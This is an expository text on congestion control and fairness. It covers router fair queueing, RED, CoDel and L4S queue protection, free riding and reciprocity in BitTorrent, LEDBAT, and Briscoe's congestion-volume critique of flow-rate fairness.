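Some content delivery networks, which run servers around the world for web sites, used initial windows well above ten packets. A window of ten follows a published specification, so it isn't cheating. A window of 50, for example, would exceed the specification and could take capacity from flows that started with ten, but only briefly, because the sender still has to slow down once it detects a loss. Operators have largely tolerated these larger windows.

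## Enforcement by routers: fair queueing, early dropping and penalties

A router can respond to overload in three ways. It can signal congestion to senders by dropping packets or setting a bit in them. It can isolate users from one another by giving each a separate share of the link. And it can penalize senders that ignore its signals by giving them less bandwidth than other senders.

Suppose three senders share a 12 Mbit/s link and none of them slows down when packets are lost. A sends at 2 Mbit/s, B at 10 and C at 24. With a single queue, the router has to drop two thirds of all packets, and a third of each sender's traffic gets through.

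| Delivered (Mbit/s) | A | B | C | C after doubling its rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single queue | 0.67 | 3.3 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Equal shares enforced | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Signals alone don't change C's best choice, because C still gains by sending more. Isolation removes that gain, and a penalty can turn it into a loss. For example, if the router held C to 2 Mbit/s until C reduced its sending rate, C would do better by slowing down.

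### One queue for each sender

In 1985, Nagle proposed a router that keeps a separate queue for each source host and takes one packet from each non-empty queue in turn. A host that sends faster only lengthens its own queue. Each host does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting, because it never misses a turn and its packets wait as little as possible. If a host keeps flooding the router, its packets can wait so long that they expire, and then none of its data arrives. If memory runs out, the router drops the last packet in the longest queue.

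Nagle thought his scheme suited choke points, such as where a local network joins a long-distance line. He didn't claim that fair routers would make a whole network fair.

His scheme also favours hosts that send large packets, because it counts packets and not bytes. A host with 1,500-byte packets gets twice the capacity of a host with 750-byte packets. In *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (1989), Demers, Keshav and Shenker corrected this by imagining a router that sends one bit from each waiting flow in turn. A real router can't do that, but it can work out when each packet would have finished if sent that way, and send whole packets in that order.

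Let *R* be the amount of data that a flow with packets always waiting would have sent so far under the imaginary scheme. *R* rises more slowly when more flows are busy. When a packet arrives, the router calculates:

- start = the larger of *R* and the finish number of the flow's previous packet
- finish = start + packet length

Whenever the link is free, the router sends the packet with the lowest finish number.

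Suppose the 12 Mbit/s link, which carries 1,500 bytes per millisecond, has two 1,500-byte packets waiting from A, two 750-byte packets from B and six 1,500-byte packets from C. A third 750-byte packet from B arrives after 4.5 milliseconds. *R* rose by 500 bytes per millisecond for the first three milliseconds, then by 750 bytes per millisecond once B had nothing left to send, so it is now 2,625. Adding the new packet's 750 bytes gives it a finish number of 3,375.

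| Packet | Finish number | Transmission starts (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 750 | 0 |
| A1 | 1,500 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| C1 | 1,500 | 2 |
| A2 | 3,000 | 3 |
| C2 | 3,000 | 4 |
| B3 | 3,375 | 5 |
| C3 | 4,500 | 5.5 |
| C4 to C6 | 6,000 to 9,000 | 6.5 to 8.5 |

B's third packet waits half a millisecond. In a single queue it would have waited 4.5 milliseconds, behind everything C had sent. The amount each flow has sent never differs by more than one maximum-size packet from what it would have sent under the imaginary scheme.

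Demers and colleagues added a small penalty. When the router drops a packet because its memory is full, it doesn't reduce the flow's finish numbers. If it had dropped C6, C's next packet would still have started from 9,000.

### Slowing down stops being a sacrifice

In one simulation, a file transfer and a typing session shared a link with a source that sent at twice the link's speed and ignored losses. With a single queue, the flooding source shut out almost all the other traffic. With fair queueing, the file transfer and the typing session got their fair shares, and the flooding source got much less than its fair share because the router counted the packets it dropped from that source against the source's share.

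Another simulation tested how senders that slow down on loss fare alongside senders that don't, which Jacobson's 1988 test of congestion avoidance had not settled. Two of the four transfers used a fixed window, and the other two slowed down under rules modelled on Jacobson and Karels's. The fixed-window pair got more throughput with a single queue, but the other pair got more with fair queueing. Demers and colleagues concluded that a single-queue router makes adopting the better rules "sacrificial", while fair queueing rewards it.

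Fair queueing also reduces delay for people who send little data. If three file transfers always have a total of 15 packets in a single queue, an occasional packet from someone else waits 14.5 packet times on average. With fair queueing, it waits 1.5 packet times, however large the transfers' windows are.

Even when routers use fair queueing, senders still need congestion control to avoid waste. In a 1989 simulation, six file transfers with fixed windows overloaded a small fair-queueing router and retransmitted so much that useful throughput was 12% below the best possible. McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren argue in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers* that the purpose of congestion control is worth reconsidering where the network itself enforces fairness.

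### Dropping early

A router that drops packets only when its queue is full makes everyone wait in a long queue. It also tends to hit many flows at once, so they slow down and speed up together. In 1993, Floyd and Jacobson proposed random early detection (RED) as a remedy. It is a form of active queue management, in which a router signals congestion before its queue is full:

1. The router keeps a running average of its queue length.
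2. While the average is below a lower threshold, it accepts every packet.
3. Between the lower and upper thresholds, it drops arriving packets at random, with a probability that rises with the average.
4. Above the upper threshold, it drops every arriving packet.

If the thresholds are 5 and 15 packets and the drop probability rises steadily from 0 to 10% between them, the router drops 5% of packets when the average queue length is 10. If the sender supports Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), the router can set a bit in the packet instead of dropping it.

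RED shortens queues and spreads losses more evenly, but it doesn't isolate flows from one another. It drops roughly the same fraction of every flow's packets, so a flow that sends twice as much still gets about twice as much through. Suppose five TCP flows share the 12 Mbit/s link with one flow that sends at 6 Mbit/s regardless of loss. With 1,460-byte packets and round-trip times of 100 milliseconds, the throughput formula gives a loss rate of 1.3%. The TCP flows slow down in response to the drops and get 1.2 Mbit/s each, while the unresponsive flow gets 5.9 Mbit/s. An equal share would be 2 Mbit/s.

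Akella and colleagues made selfish equilibria efficient again with a mechanism based on CHOKe, which adds one step to RED. When the average queue is above the lower threshold, the router compares each arriving packet with one chosen at random from the queue. If both belong to the same flow, it drops both. Otherwise it treats the new packet as RED would.

If a flow's packets make up a fraction *h* of the queue, an arriving packet from that flow finds a match with probability *h* and reduces the flow's total in the queue by one. Otherwise, the packet increases that total by at most one. The average change is therefore at most 1 − 2*h*, which is negative when *h* is more than half, so no flow can hold over half the queue for long. But a sender can avoid most of the penalty by splitting its traffic into ten flows, each with 6% of the queue, because each packet finds a match only 6% of the time.

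### Finding the offenders

Floyd and Fall wanted to keep the single queue and restrict only the few fast flows that abused it. RED makes these flows easier to find, because its drops are a random sample of the traffic. If a flow accounts for 30% of recent drops, it probably sent about 30% of recent packets. Floyd and Fall proposed three tests for routers to apply when the link is congested:

- **Is the flow TCP-friendly?** Its rate shouldn't exceed what the throughput formula gives for the largest packet size on the link, the shortest plausible round-trip time and the router's own drop rate.
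- **Does it respond?** If the drop rate more than quadruples, a TCP flow should roughly halve its rate. A flow that keeps sending at over 90% of its earlier rate fails.
- **Is its share out of proportion?** If *n* flows have recently lost packets, a flow fails if it has more than ln(3*n*)/*n* of the traffic and its rate is also high for the level of congestion. The limit is 34% for ten flows and 5.7% for a hundred.

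The friendliness test depends on a flow's round-trip time, which a router doesn't know. Floyd and Fall suggested using twice the delay of the attached link instead. With 1,500-byte packets and 1% loss, this gives a limit of 2.9 Mbit/s for a link with a 25-millisecond delay and 73 Mbit/s for a link with a one-millisecond delay. Very few flows would exceed the higher limit. A flow can pass the responsiveness test by halving its rate and still have more bandwidth than its neighbours if it started fast enough. The test of proportion can catch a TCP flow that follows every rule but has a short round-trip time.

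They therefore recommended that a router should slow a flow with too large a share only to the rate of other fast flows, but could give an unresponsive flow less than responsive flows get. The bigger penalty is a stronger deterrent, but it does more harm if the router has misjudged the flow.

They considered such penalties necessary even where routers isolate flows, because they thought fair queueing encourages a sender to always keep packets in its queue so that it never misses a turn. This seems to contradict Demers and colleagues because the two groups had different senders in mind. A file transfer has to resend whatever it loses, so it gains nothing by flooding its own queue, whereas a live video program that can tolerate losses has much less reason to slow down.

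Floyd and Fall hadn't settled on a specific design and thought it mattered more that routers deploy some mechanism of this kind. Their tests don't appear to have come into general use.

### CoDel and FQ-CoDel

RED proved hard to configure, because the right thresholds depend on the link's speed and traffic. In 2012, Kathleen Nichols and Van Jacobson published CoDel ("controlled delay"), which measures how long packets wait instead of how many are waiting. A burst may briefly fill the queue without doing harm, so CoDel uses the smallest delay over a period. If every packet for 100 milliseconds has waited more than five milliseconds, the router drops one packet. While the delay stays too high, it drops another after 100 milliseconds, then after a further 71, 58 and 50. Each interval is 100 milliseconds divided by the square root of the number of drops so far. TCP's rate depends on the square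 root of the loss rate, so this schedule slows a TCP flow down steadily.

CoDel on its own has RED's weakness, because a sender that ignores the drops keeps its advantage. FQ-CoDel addresses this by adding separate queues. The router uses each packet's addresses, ports and protocol to assign its flow to one of 1,024 queues. It serves the queues in turn, sharing capacity by bytes rather than packets, and runs CoDel separately on each. Queues that have just become active go first, so a short exchange such as an address lookup hardly waits. If memory runs out, the router drops packets from the largest queue. An unresponsive flow therefore fills its own queue and loses packets from it.

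Two flows may land in the same queue by chance. With 100 active flows, each has about a 9% chance of sharing its queue with another.

### Objections to isolation

Demers and colleagues couldn't say whether a fair-queueing router could keep up with optical fibre at an affordable price. A 100 Gbit/s link sends a 1,500-byte packet in 0.12 microseconds, and the router would have to look up the flow and choose the next packet in that time. Some designs reduce this work by approximating fair queueing. FQ-CoDel uses a fixed set of queues so that it doesn't have to sort packets by finish number. In another design, routers at the edge of a network label each packet with its flow's rate, so routers in the core can decide what to drop without keeping records of flows. The fastest links also aren't the ones that most need isolation. *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations* (2026), by Livingood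 of the large American cable company Comcast, places the most common bottlenecks in home Wi-Fi, the home router and the provider's router that serves a group of homes.

Deciding who counts as a user is harder. Demers and colleagues considered four answers and found a flaw in each:

| A user is | Problem |
|---|---|
| A source | It holds back file servers that send to many people |
| A destination | Unwanted packets use up the receiver's share |
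| A program on a host | People start more programs |
| A source-destination pair | An attacker can send to many destinations |

They chose pairs as the best compromise. Nagle's router has a similar weakness, since an attacker can forge many source addresses, but he set this aside as a security problem. With per-flow queues, a user can get a larger share without forging anything. If one of three users on the 12 Mbit/s link opens ten connections and the others open one each, that user gets 10 Mbit/s. With a queue for each user, everyone gets 4 Mbit/s. An access provider can enforce this equal split because it knows which line each packet came from, and a customer can't easily get more lines. A router in the middle of the Internet usually lacks that information.

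Another objection, pressed by Bob Briscoe, is that per-flow scheduling takes choices away from the endpoints. A video call may need extra capacity for a second when the picture changes, and a download could easily give way, but the router holds both to the same rate. Some programs for background transfers slow down when they detect delay caused by other traffic. In a queue of their own they don't detect that delay, so they take a full share.

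Demers and colleagues' partial answer was to give some flows more turns than others, though they called the politics of assigning these weights "truly vexing". Isolation takes away some control over how flows divide the link, but they argued that it gives programmers more freedom in how they use their share, because a sender can try a new congestion control algorithm without harming its neighbours or losing out to them.

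### Limits set by access providers

The most familiar form of isolation is the speed limit in an Internet subscription. Providers often enforce it with a token bucket. Tokens accumulate at the subscribed rate, up to a maximum, and each byte sent uses one. Suppose the rate is 100 Mbit/s and the bucket holds five megabytes. A customer who starts sending at 500 Mbit/s empties the bucket in a tenth of a second. After that, a provider that polices traffic drops the excess, while one that shapes traffic holds it in a queue and sends it later.

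The limit covers everything the customer sends, so opening more connections doesn't raise it. Some researchers think this kind of isolation has made competition between customers rare. But the limit applies even when the network is idle, and it doesn't stop one program from crowding out another in the same home.

Home equipment can deal with that. Many Linux distributions use FQ-CoDel by default, as does OpenWrt, a free operating system for home routers. *A PIE-Based AQM for DOCSIS Cable Modems* (White and Pan, 2015) reports that version 3.1 of the cable industry's DOCSIS standard requires modems to support active queue management. It describes the PIE algorithm, which drops packets at random with a probability based on delay. Linux and FreeBSD offer FQ-PIE, a variant with separate queues.

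### L4S and its guarded queue

L4S (low latency, low loss and scalable throughput) is a newer system that relies mainly on signals. Its senders respond to ECN marks in small steps, so their rate is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of packets marked. The router can therefore mark packets very often. Livingood gives the interval between signals on a 1 Gbit/s path with a 50-millisecond round-trip time as 4.75 minutes for standard TCP, 1.6 seconds for CUBIC and 12.5 milliseconds for L4S.

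The router has one queue for L4S and other low-delay traffic and one for everything else. Ordinary TCP's rate is proportional to 1/√*p*, where *p* is the fraction of its packets dropped, so the router makes *p* proportional to the square of the fraction of L4S packets it marks. If it marks 20% of L4S packets, it drops 1% of the others, which gives the two kinds of flow roughly equal rates. The queues don't isolate users within either class, so an aggressive sender can still take capacity from others in the ordinary queue.

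Packets marked for the low-delay queue get no extra capacity, which Livingood argues removes an incentive to mark them falsely. Ordinary TCP would also do badly there, because it needs a longer queue to keep the link full. A careless or malicious sender could still increase the delay for everyone else using the queue. Briscoe and White, in *The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency*, describe how cable equipment guards against this.

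The router multiplies each packet's size by the current marking probability and adds the result to the flow's score. The score falls at a constant rate of about 4 Mbit/s. If the probability is 50%, a flow sending at 20 Mbit/s adds 10 Mbit/s to its score, so the score climbs. A game sending at 1 Mbit/s adds only 0.5 Mbit/s, so its score keeps returning to zero. When the queueing delay exceeds a threshold, one millisecond by default, the router moves packets from high-scoring flows to the ordinary queue. The score limit gets stricter as the delay grows.

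This penalty is mild, since the packets lose their low delay but may still arrive. A sender that responds to marks can also predict it, because the score uses the same probability that determines the marks. Such a sender avoids the penalty if it keeps the rate of its marked traffic below 4 Mbit/s. Briscoe and White can't give a similar guarantee for flows that don't respond, because the safe rate for those flows depends on the link's capacity and on other people's traffic.

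Comcast began offering L4S to customers in January 2025. The first applications to use it included Apple's FaceTime and game services from Nvidia and Valve. According to Livingood, L4S covered more than ten million homes by January 2026. The count of homes is a better measure than the count of devices, because Comcast's device estimates range from 300 to 360 million.

Livingood reports that active queue management cut the delay of downloaded packets on a busy connection from about 65 milliseconds to 33, and that the low-delay queue cut it further to 18. These are the company's own figures for the 99th percentile, so only one packet in a hundred took longer. Two thirds of the improvement came from managing the ordinary queue better, which required no changes to the applications.

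At a meeting in March 2026, Stuart Cheshire of Apple reported that some networks erase ECN marks or set them wrongly, which reduces throughput (IETF, 2026). Older routers that use ECN with a single queue mark L4S and ordinary packets alike. Because an L4S sender slows down less for each mark, it can take more than its share of the link. *Operational Guidance on Coexistence with Classic ECN during L4S Deployment* (White, 2026) addresses this problem, and the IETF's working group was still reviewing the guidance in July. That month, engineers from Apple, Google, Netflix and Nokia took part in an event to test whether different L4S algorithms share a link properly (White, 2026, *L4S Interop Event @ IETF Hackathon*).

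## Reciprocity in peer-to-peer file sharing

Where routers don't enforce restraint, users can sometimes enforce it among themselves through reciprocity, which means making one's own restraint or contribution conditional on how the other party behaves. Reciprocity doesn't work in TCP because a sender that loses a packet has no information about which flows overloaded the link. If it sent faster in retaliation, it would hurt every flow on the link, including its own.

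Reciprocity is easier in peer-to-peer file sharing, where users' computers ("peers") send files directly to one another. A peer has the address of each peer it deals with, can measure what that peer sends, and can stop uploading to it without affecting the others.

### Free riding on Gnutella

Gnutella, a file-sharing network released in 2000, let people download whether or not they shared anything. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) found that almost 70% of users shared no files.

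Adar and Huberman ran a modified Gnutella program for 24 hours in August 2000 and logged the messages in which peers report how many files they share. Of 33,335 peers, the top 1% shared 37% of the files, and the top 20% shared 98%. Many of the others who shared files had little that people wanted. In a sample of 11,585 peers with files to offer, 63% never answered a search. Gnutella conceals who is searching, so Adar and Huberman couldn't measure how much the free riders downloaded.

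They warned that the network might collapse. The few peers with popular files would have all their connections in use, and record companies would need to sue only those few. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* disputed this prediction with a mathematical model in which such networks work well despite a lot of free riding. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reported that performance was getting worse, but the network was still running five years after the warning.

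### BitTorrent's rule

Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent to make people upload while they download. Everyone fetching the same file joins a "swarm", and a server called a tracker gives each peer a random list of the others. The file comes in pieces, typically of a quarter megabyte, which peers trade until they have them all. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes how a peer chooses whom to upload to:

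1. It uploads to a fixed number of peers at a time, four by default, and refuses the others. BitTorrent's terms for this are "unchoking" and "choking".
2. Every ten seconds, it ranks the other peers by how fast they have been sending to it, using an average over about 20 seconds.
3. It gives all but one of its upload slots to the fastest of them.
4. It gives the last slot to a peer picked at random, whatever that peer has sent, and picks again every 30 seconds.

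The random slot gives newcomers their first pieces and helps a peer find better partners. Ten seconds is long enough for a new TCP transfer to reach full speed.

Suppose peer P can upload 80 kilobytes a second (KB/s), so each slot is worth 20. Six other peers want its pieces.

| Peer | Sends to P (KB/s) | Gets from P (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 14 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
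| E | 4 | 0 |
| F (random choice) | 0 | 20 |

Suppose F starts sending 25 KB/s back after ten seconds. When its 30 seconds are up, its average has reached 25 KB/s, so F earns a slot and C loses its slot.

Once P has the whole file, the rule gives it no reason to keep uploading, and Cohen noted that many people stop then. But the standard program kept uploading until the user closed its window, so people who left it open contributed by default. Peers that have the whole file and still upload are called seeds.

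### Downloading without uploading

The random slot and the seeds both give data to peers that have sent nothing. BitThief (Locher, Moore and colleagues, *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, 2006) downloads entire files this way and never uploads any real data. *On Thieves and Terrorists in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Schmid, 2007) explains that BitThief opens as many connections as it can and asks the tracker for more peers far more often than the usual once every 15 minutes. In private communities that ban people who upload too little, it also reports uploads that never happened, and the trackers accepted every false report.

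The free-riding client finished all its test downloads. It was fast with many seeds, or with one slow seed when the other peers had little to trade. It did badly with one fast seed, because the other peers then filled their upload slots with partners that uploaded to them in return.

Only about 100 IP addresses a day were using BitThief in 2007, but widespread use could have been harmful. In experiments on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, Sherman, Stavrou and colleagues found that free riding could seriously degrade performance.

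### Uploading just enough

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues presented BitTyrant in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007). This client does upload, but it tries to send each peer only as much as it must to get data in return. They calculated from measurements of about 300,000 BitTorrent addresses that a peer sending about 14 KB/s to each partner was almost certain to get something back. A peer sending 100 KB/s to each partner could cut its rate to 15 KB/s and lower its chance of getting data back by only 1%. Cutting further, from 15 to 10 KB/s, would lower the chance by about 40%.

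For each peer, BitTyrant estimates *u*, the upload rate needed to earn repayment, and *d*, the rate at which that peer repays. It then follows these steps:

1. Rank the peers by *d*/*u*.
2. Upload to them in that order until the upload capacity runs out.
3. If a peer has repaid for three rounds, lower its *u* by 10%. If it hasn't repaid an upload, raise its *u* by 20%.

For example, if a peer keeps repaying 15 KB/s, BitTyrant tries 13.5. If repayment then stops, it goes up to 16.2.

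Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and an ordinary program, Azureus, side by side in 114 real swarms, limiting each program's uploads to 128 KB/s. In the median swarm, Azureus took 1.72 times as long as BitTyrant to download the file. BitTyrant was at least twice as fast in a quarter of the swarms.

Stinginess explains only part of this gain. *Unveiling BitTyrant* attributes most of it to BitTyrant connecting to more peers than Azureus does, which gives it more chances to benefit from other peers' generosity.

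If every peer uses BitTyrant, the effect depends on what the program does with the capacity it saves. Piatek and colleagues tested this with 350 PlanetLab nodes. When every peer ran BitTyrant but still gave away its spare capacity, downloads got faster on average, because fast peers put their capacity to use sooner. They then capped fast peers' uploads at 100 KB/s, the point beyond which uploading more hardly sped up their own downloads. Compared with an uncapped swarm, the average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for slow peers, and from 108 to 190 seconds for peers with 100 KB/s of capacity.

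Each user would still have gained by switching to BitTyrant, whatever the others did. Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well because a few fast peers gave more than they had to, and because most people used the software as it came and didn't try to cheat. The released version of BitTyrant didn't test how selfish people would be with spare capacity because, according to the BitTyrant website, it always gave that capacity away, even when this might not speed up the user's own downloads.

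### An auction instead of tit-for-tat

Cohen called his rule a variant of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The best response to tit-for-tat in a long series of games is to cooperate every time. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argued in *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) that this is not the best response to BitTorrent's rule. Each peer in effect auctions its upload slots, and other peers bid with the data they send. All winners get the same prize, so the best bid is the lowest one that still wins.

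In the example, A sends 32 KB/s and gets 20 back, the same as C gets for 14. A could cut its rate to 11, just above D's 10, and still get 20. Or it could pose as two peers and send 16 KB/s from each. Both would send more than C, so A would get 40 KB/s for the same 32. Many BitTorrent programs refuse multiple connections from one IP address, so A would need a second address.

Levin and colleagues proposed that peers divide their upload capacity in proportion to what they receive:

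upload to *j* = capacity × (what *j* sent last round) / (what everyone sent last round)

Their program, PropShare, uses 80% of its capacity for this and 20% to try out new partners. With 64 of its 80 KB/s to divide, P would send 25.6 to A, 16 to B, 11.2 to C, 8 to D and 3.2 to E. If A cut its rate to 11, it would get only 11.9. A would gain nothing by posing as two peers, because its two shares would add up to the same 25.6.

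Proportional sharing isn't always an exact Nash equilibrium, because a peer may do slightly better by sending nothing to partners that send little in return. But in simulations, even a peer with complete information about everyone's capacity and bids gained well under 1% by departing from the rule.

PropShare was faster than ordinary BitTorrent in 20 of 21 real swarms, though BitTyrant was often faster still. On PlanetLab, BitTyrant users did best when few others used it, while PropShare users kept their advantage over ordinary BitTorrent as their numbers grew. When everyone else ran BitTyrant, a single PropShare peer took 70.5 seconds on average, compared with 86.9 for a BitTyrant peer. But a swarm running only PropShare was slower than one running only BitTyrant, because BitTyrant peers recognise one another and raise their rates together. Levin and colleagues suspected that someone could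 exploit this behaviour.

Proportional sharing rewards a peer for uploading only while that peer is still downloading, so it gives no one a reason to stay on as a seed. Levin and colleagues left that problem to others.

### File sharing that gives way

BitTorrent's rule determines which peers receive uploads, but it doesn't protect other traffic on the same links. A BitTorrent program can keep several TCP connections busy for hours and fill the queue in the user's modem. If a home line can send 1 Mbit/s and its modem stores 128 kilobytes, a full queue delays every outgoing packet by about a second. The next section examines complaints that file sharers also took too much bandwidth from their neighbours.

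In 2007, Comcast interfered with some of its customers' BitTorrent uploads by sending forged reset packets, which made the TCP software at both ends close the connection. Comcast defended this as a way to manage congestion.

BitTorrent, Inc., which Cohen had co-founded, began testing a protocol that gives way to other traffic in late 2008 and made it standard in its μTorrent program in 2010. Shalunov and Hazel, who worked at BitTorrent, Inc., published the method with colleagues in 2012 as an experimental IETF specification, *Low Extra Delay Background Transport (LEDBAT)*. It is for "background" transfers such as file sharing and software updates, for which Shalunov and colleagues thought standard TCP might be too aggressive.

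A LEDBAT sender takes the lowest one-way delay it has recently measured as the delay of an empty path and treats anything above that as queueing delay. Each round trip, it changes its window by about

(target − queueing delay) / target

packets, with a target of at most 100 milliseconds. At a queueing delay of 50 milliseconds, the window grows by half a packet. At 150 milliseconds, it shrinks by half a packet. Standard TCP keeps adding data until the queue overflows, so in a large shared queue, LEDBAT backs off and leaves most of the link to TCP. When the link is otherwise idle, LEDBAT can use all of it.

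This restraint isn't reciprocal, because a LEDBAT flow gives way whether or not the other flows would do the same. But much of the benefit goes to the person running the program. On the home line above, LEDBAT keeps the delay from uploads to about a tenth of a second, so the user can browse or make calls without stopping the transfer. The user's neighbours and provider benefit too. BitTorrent, Inc. gained a program that people had less reason to switch off and providers had less reason to block. The transfer is slower when the link is busy, but this matters little for a file that takes hours anyway.

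These private benefits would have been a reason to adopt LEDBAT even without the dispute, so the order of events doesn't show that Comcast's interference caused the change. WordDisk's *Low Extra Delay Background Transport*, an encyclopedia-style page, cites an estimate that LEDBAT once carried 13–20% of Internet traffic.

Comcast changed its methods before LEDBAT was in wide use. In March 2008, it agreed to work with BitTorrent, Inc. and promised a system that wouldn't single out any protocol. That August, the Federal Communications Commission ordered it to stop the interference by the end of the year. In 2010, a court ruled that the commission had lacked the authority to issue that order, but Comcast kept its new system. When part of its network was close to congestion, the system temporarily lowered the priority of traffic from the customers using the most capacity there. The system didn't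 account for whether their traffic gave way to others, so a heavy user of LEDBAT could still lose priority.

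## Three measures of fairness: equal rates, cost and harm

In its 2008 system, Comcast judged customers by how much capacity each used while the network was congested. TCP's rules apply to each flow separately, whoever owns it, so the same customer can be fair by one measure and unfair by the other.

Suppose users A and B share a 21 Mbit/s link. A downloads one 7.5-megabyte file, while B keeps twenty downloads running for ten hours. All the flows run standard TCP with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, so each gets 1 Mbit/s, and the loss rate, calculated from the throughput formula, is about 2%. A's transfer takes a minute. When it ends, another user starts a similar one, and this continues until B has finished.

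### Equal rates

Under flow-rate fairness, a division is fair if flows that share a bottleneck get equal rates. The usual measure is Jain's index, which Jain and two colleagues published in 1984 and Chiu and Jain later applied to AIMD. It is the square of the total rate, divided by *n* times the sum of the squared rates. For the 21 flows, this is 21² / (21 × 21) = 1, the maximum. If we count the two users instead, it is (1 + 20)² / (2 × (1² + 20²)) = 0.55, close to the two-user minimum of 0.5. The formula doesn't determine whether we should count flows or users.

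The index also does not show which algorithm gets the larger share. *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) points out that a 90/10 split between an old algorithm and a new one scores 0.61 whichever gets the 90, although people using the old algorithm would object only if the new one got the larger share. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three BBR flows against one CUBIC flow under two sets of network conditions. The index was 0.8 both times, but CUBIC dominated in one test and BBR in the other.

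Equal rates can waste capacity too. A standard TCP flow can't fill half of a 10 Gbit/s link because it recovers slowly from losses. A rule of equal rates would stop a flow with a newer algorithm from using the unused capacity. Max-min fairness allows the newer flow to take it, since this doesn't reduce the older flow's rate.

### Briscoe's argument for cost

Bob Briscoe, then at the British telephone company BT, wanted engineers to stop judging fairness by flow rates altogether. The argument of Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, runs roughly as follows:

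1. Fairness is a relation between people or organisations, and a flow is only a transfer between two programs. Briscoe compares equal flow rates to food rations that count as fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets.
2. Anyone can create more flows. A router can't reliably tell which flows belong to the same person, and three pairs of computers can relay parts of one another's traffic so that their three flows look like nine.
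3. Equal rates ignore how long a flow lasts. Suppose a refugee camp divides each loaf equally among the people queueing for it. If one person is in every queue and the others are always different, equal slices don't make equal rations.
4. A flow's rate measures neither its benefit nor its cost. A bit in a text message may be worth vastly more than a bit of video, and sending quickly over an uncongested link costs other users nothing.
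5. The cost that users impose on others is the congestion they cause. If people are accountable for that cost, how much they benefit is their own business.

Congestion volume measures this cost. It is a user's sending rate multiplied by the level of congestion, added up over time. At a constant loss rate, it is the data sent times the loss rate, which is the amount of the user's data that routers drop (or mark, if they mark packets instead). In Briscoe's example, two users send at 200 and 300 kbit/s into a 450 kbit/s line for half a second. A tenth of the traffic doesn't fit, so their congestion volumes are 10 and 15 kilobits.

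For A and B, the figures are:

| | Data sent (megabytes) | Loss rate | Congestion volume (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's transfer | 7.5 | 2% | 0.15 |
| B in the same minute | 150 | 2% | 3 |
| B over ten hours | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 |
| B, if the link were much less busy | 90,000 | 0.01% | 9 |

Over the ten hours, B causes 12,000 times as much congestion as A, even though every flow gets the same rate. The last row shows that B can send just as much data and cause very little congestion by choosing a quiet time, so a simple limit on data wouldn't work as a limit on congestion.

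B could also shorten A's wait without finishing any later. If the twenty downloads paused whenever a short transfer arrived, A would wait 2.9 seconds instead of 60, and B would still finish after ten hours because the downloads would have the whole link for the rest of each minute. LEDBAT behaves somewhat like this, but B gains nothing under standard TCP by using it.

Briscoe built on Frank Kelly's proof that total utility is highest when users face the cost of the congestion they cause. The resulting rates are proportionally fair, weighted by what each user is willing to pay, but Briscoe regarded them as a result of fairness, not the test of it. He also insisted that he wasn't proposing to bill households for congestion, since a provider could keep its flat monthly fee and limit how much congestion the fee covers.

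The first three premises are hard to dispute, and the twenty downloads illustrate two of them. The fifth is much more open to question because it makes fairness depend on what people have paid. Briscoe accepted that a market reproduces existing inequalities, but suggested that a university, for example, could buy capacity at the market price and then divide it equally among its students. In *why fair sharing?*, a message to a research mailing list, Antonov (2007) objected that Internet providers maximise profit, so they have a reason to favour their most profitable customers rather than share out costs. If B were alone on the link, the measure would still count the packets that the twenty flows made one another lose, which is odd because those losses would affect nobody else.

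### Re-ECN and ConEx

A provider that wants to limit a customer's congestion volume has to measure it where the customer's traffic enters the network. With ordinary ECN, the marks build up along the path, so the full count is visible only at the receiver's end. Briscoe's proposal, re-ECN, has the sender declare the expected congestion in advance:

1. Routers mark packets when they are congested, and the receiver reports the marks to the sender.
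2. The sender puts a matching amount of "credit" into the packets it sends next.
3. Congestion along the path uses up the credit, so any network on the way can tell from the remaining balance how much congestion lies ahead.
4. The network delivers the packets only if the balance stays at zero or above, which discourages senders from declaring too little.
5. The sender's provider adds up the congestion its customer causes and can slow a customer who exceeds an allowance.

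With an allowance of one gigabyte a month, B would run out after about five and a half hours of downloading at 2% loss, while A could fetch more than 6,000 files. Networks could settle accounts with each other in the same way, by measuring the congestion that one neighbour's traffic causes beyond their shared border.

The IETF later took up the idea as Congestion Exposure (ConEx) and published experimental specifications in 2016, but the system didn't come into wide use. Floyd and Allman had predicted in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (2008) that it would be difficult to deploy. The system needed routers that mark packets, equipment at both ends of a connection to police them, and new contracts between providers that took congestion into account, and each of these was of little use without the others. Briscoe conceded that nobody had an incentive to accept such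 limits voluntarily, though he noted that people already accepted the limits TCP imposed.

Floyd and Allman were making a forecast, so their explanation is plausible but not proven. It fits what providers did instead, since Comcast could install its own system without anyone else's help. Briscoe and White later used congestion volume in their design for L4S queue protection, but they applied it to each flow separately, even though Briscoe had earlier wanted to abandon the flow as the unit of fairness.

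### A defence of rough equality

Floyd and Allman wrote their 2008 document in response to Briscoe's, though they said it was not a rebuttal. They defended rough equality among flows on practical grounds: it required no special scheduling or enforcement in routers and only simple contracts between providers. It had worked, however imperfectly, for twenty years, and it gave everyone a reasonable chance of getting some capacity. They compared it to democracy, which Churchill called the worst form of government except for all the others. They didn't claim that equal flow rates were the best possible goal or had any basis in philosophy.

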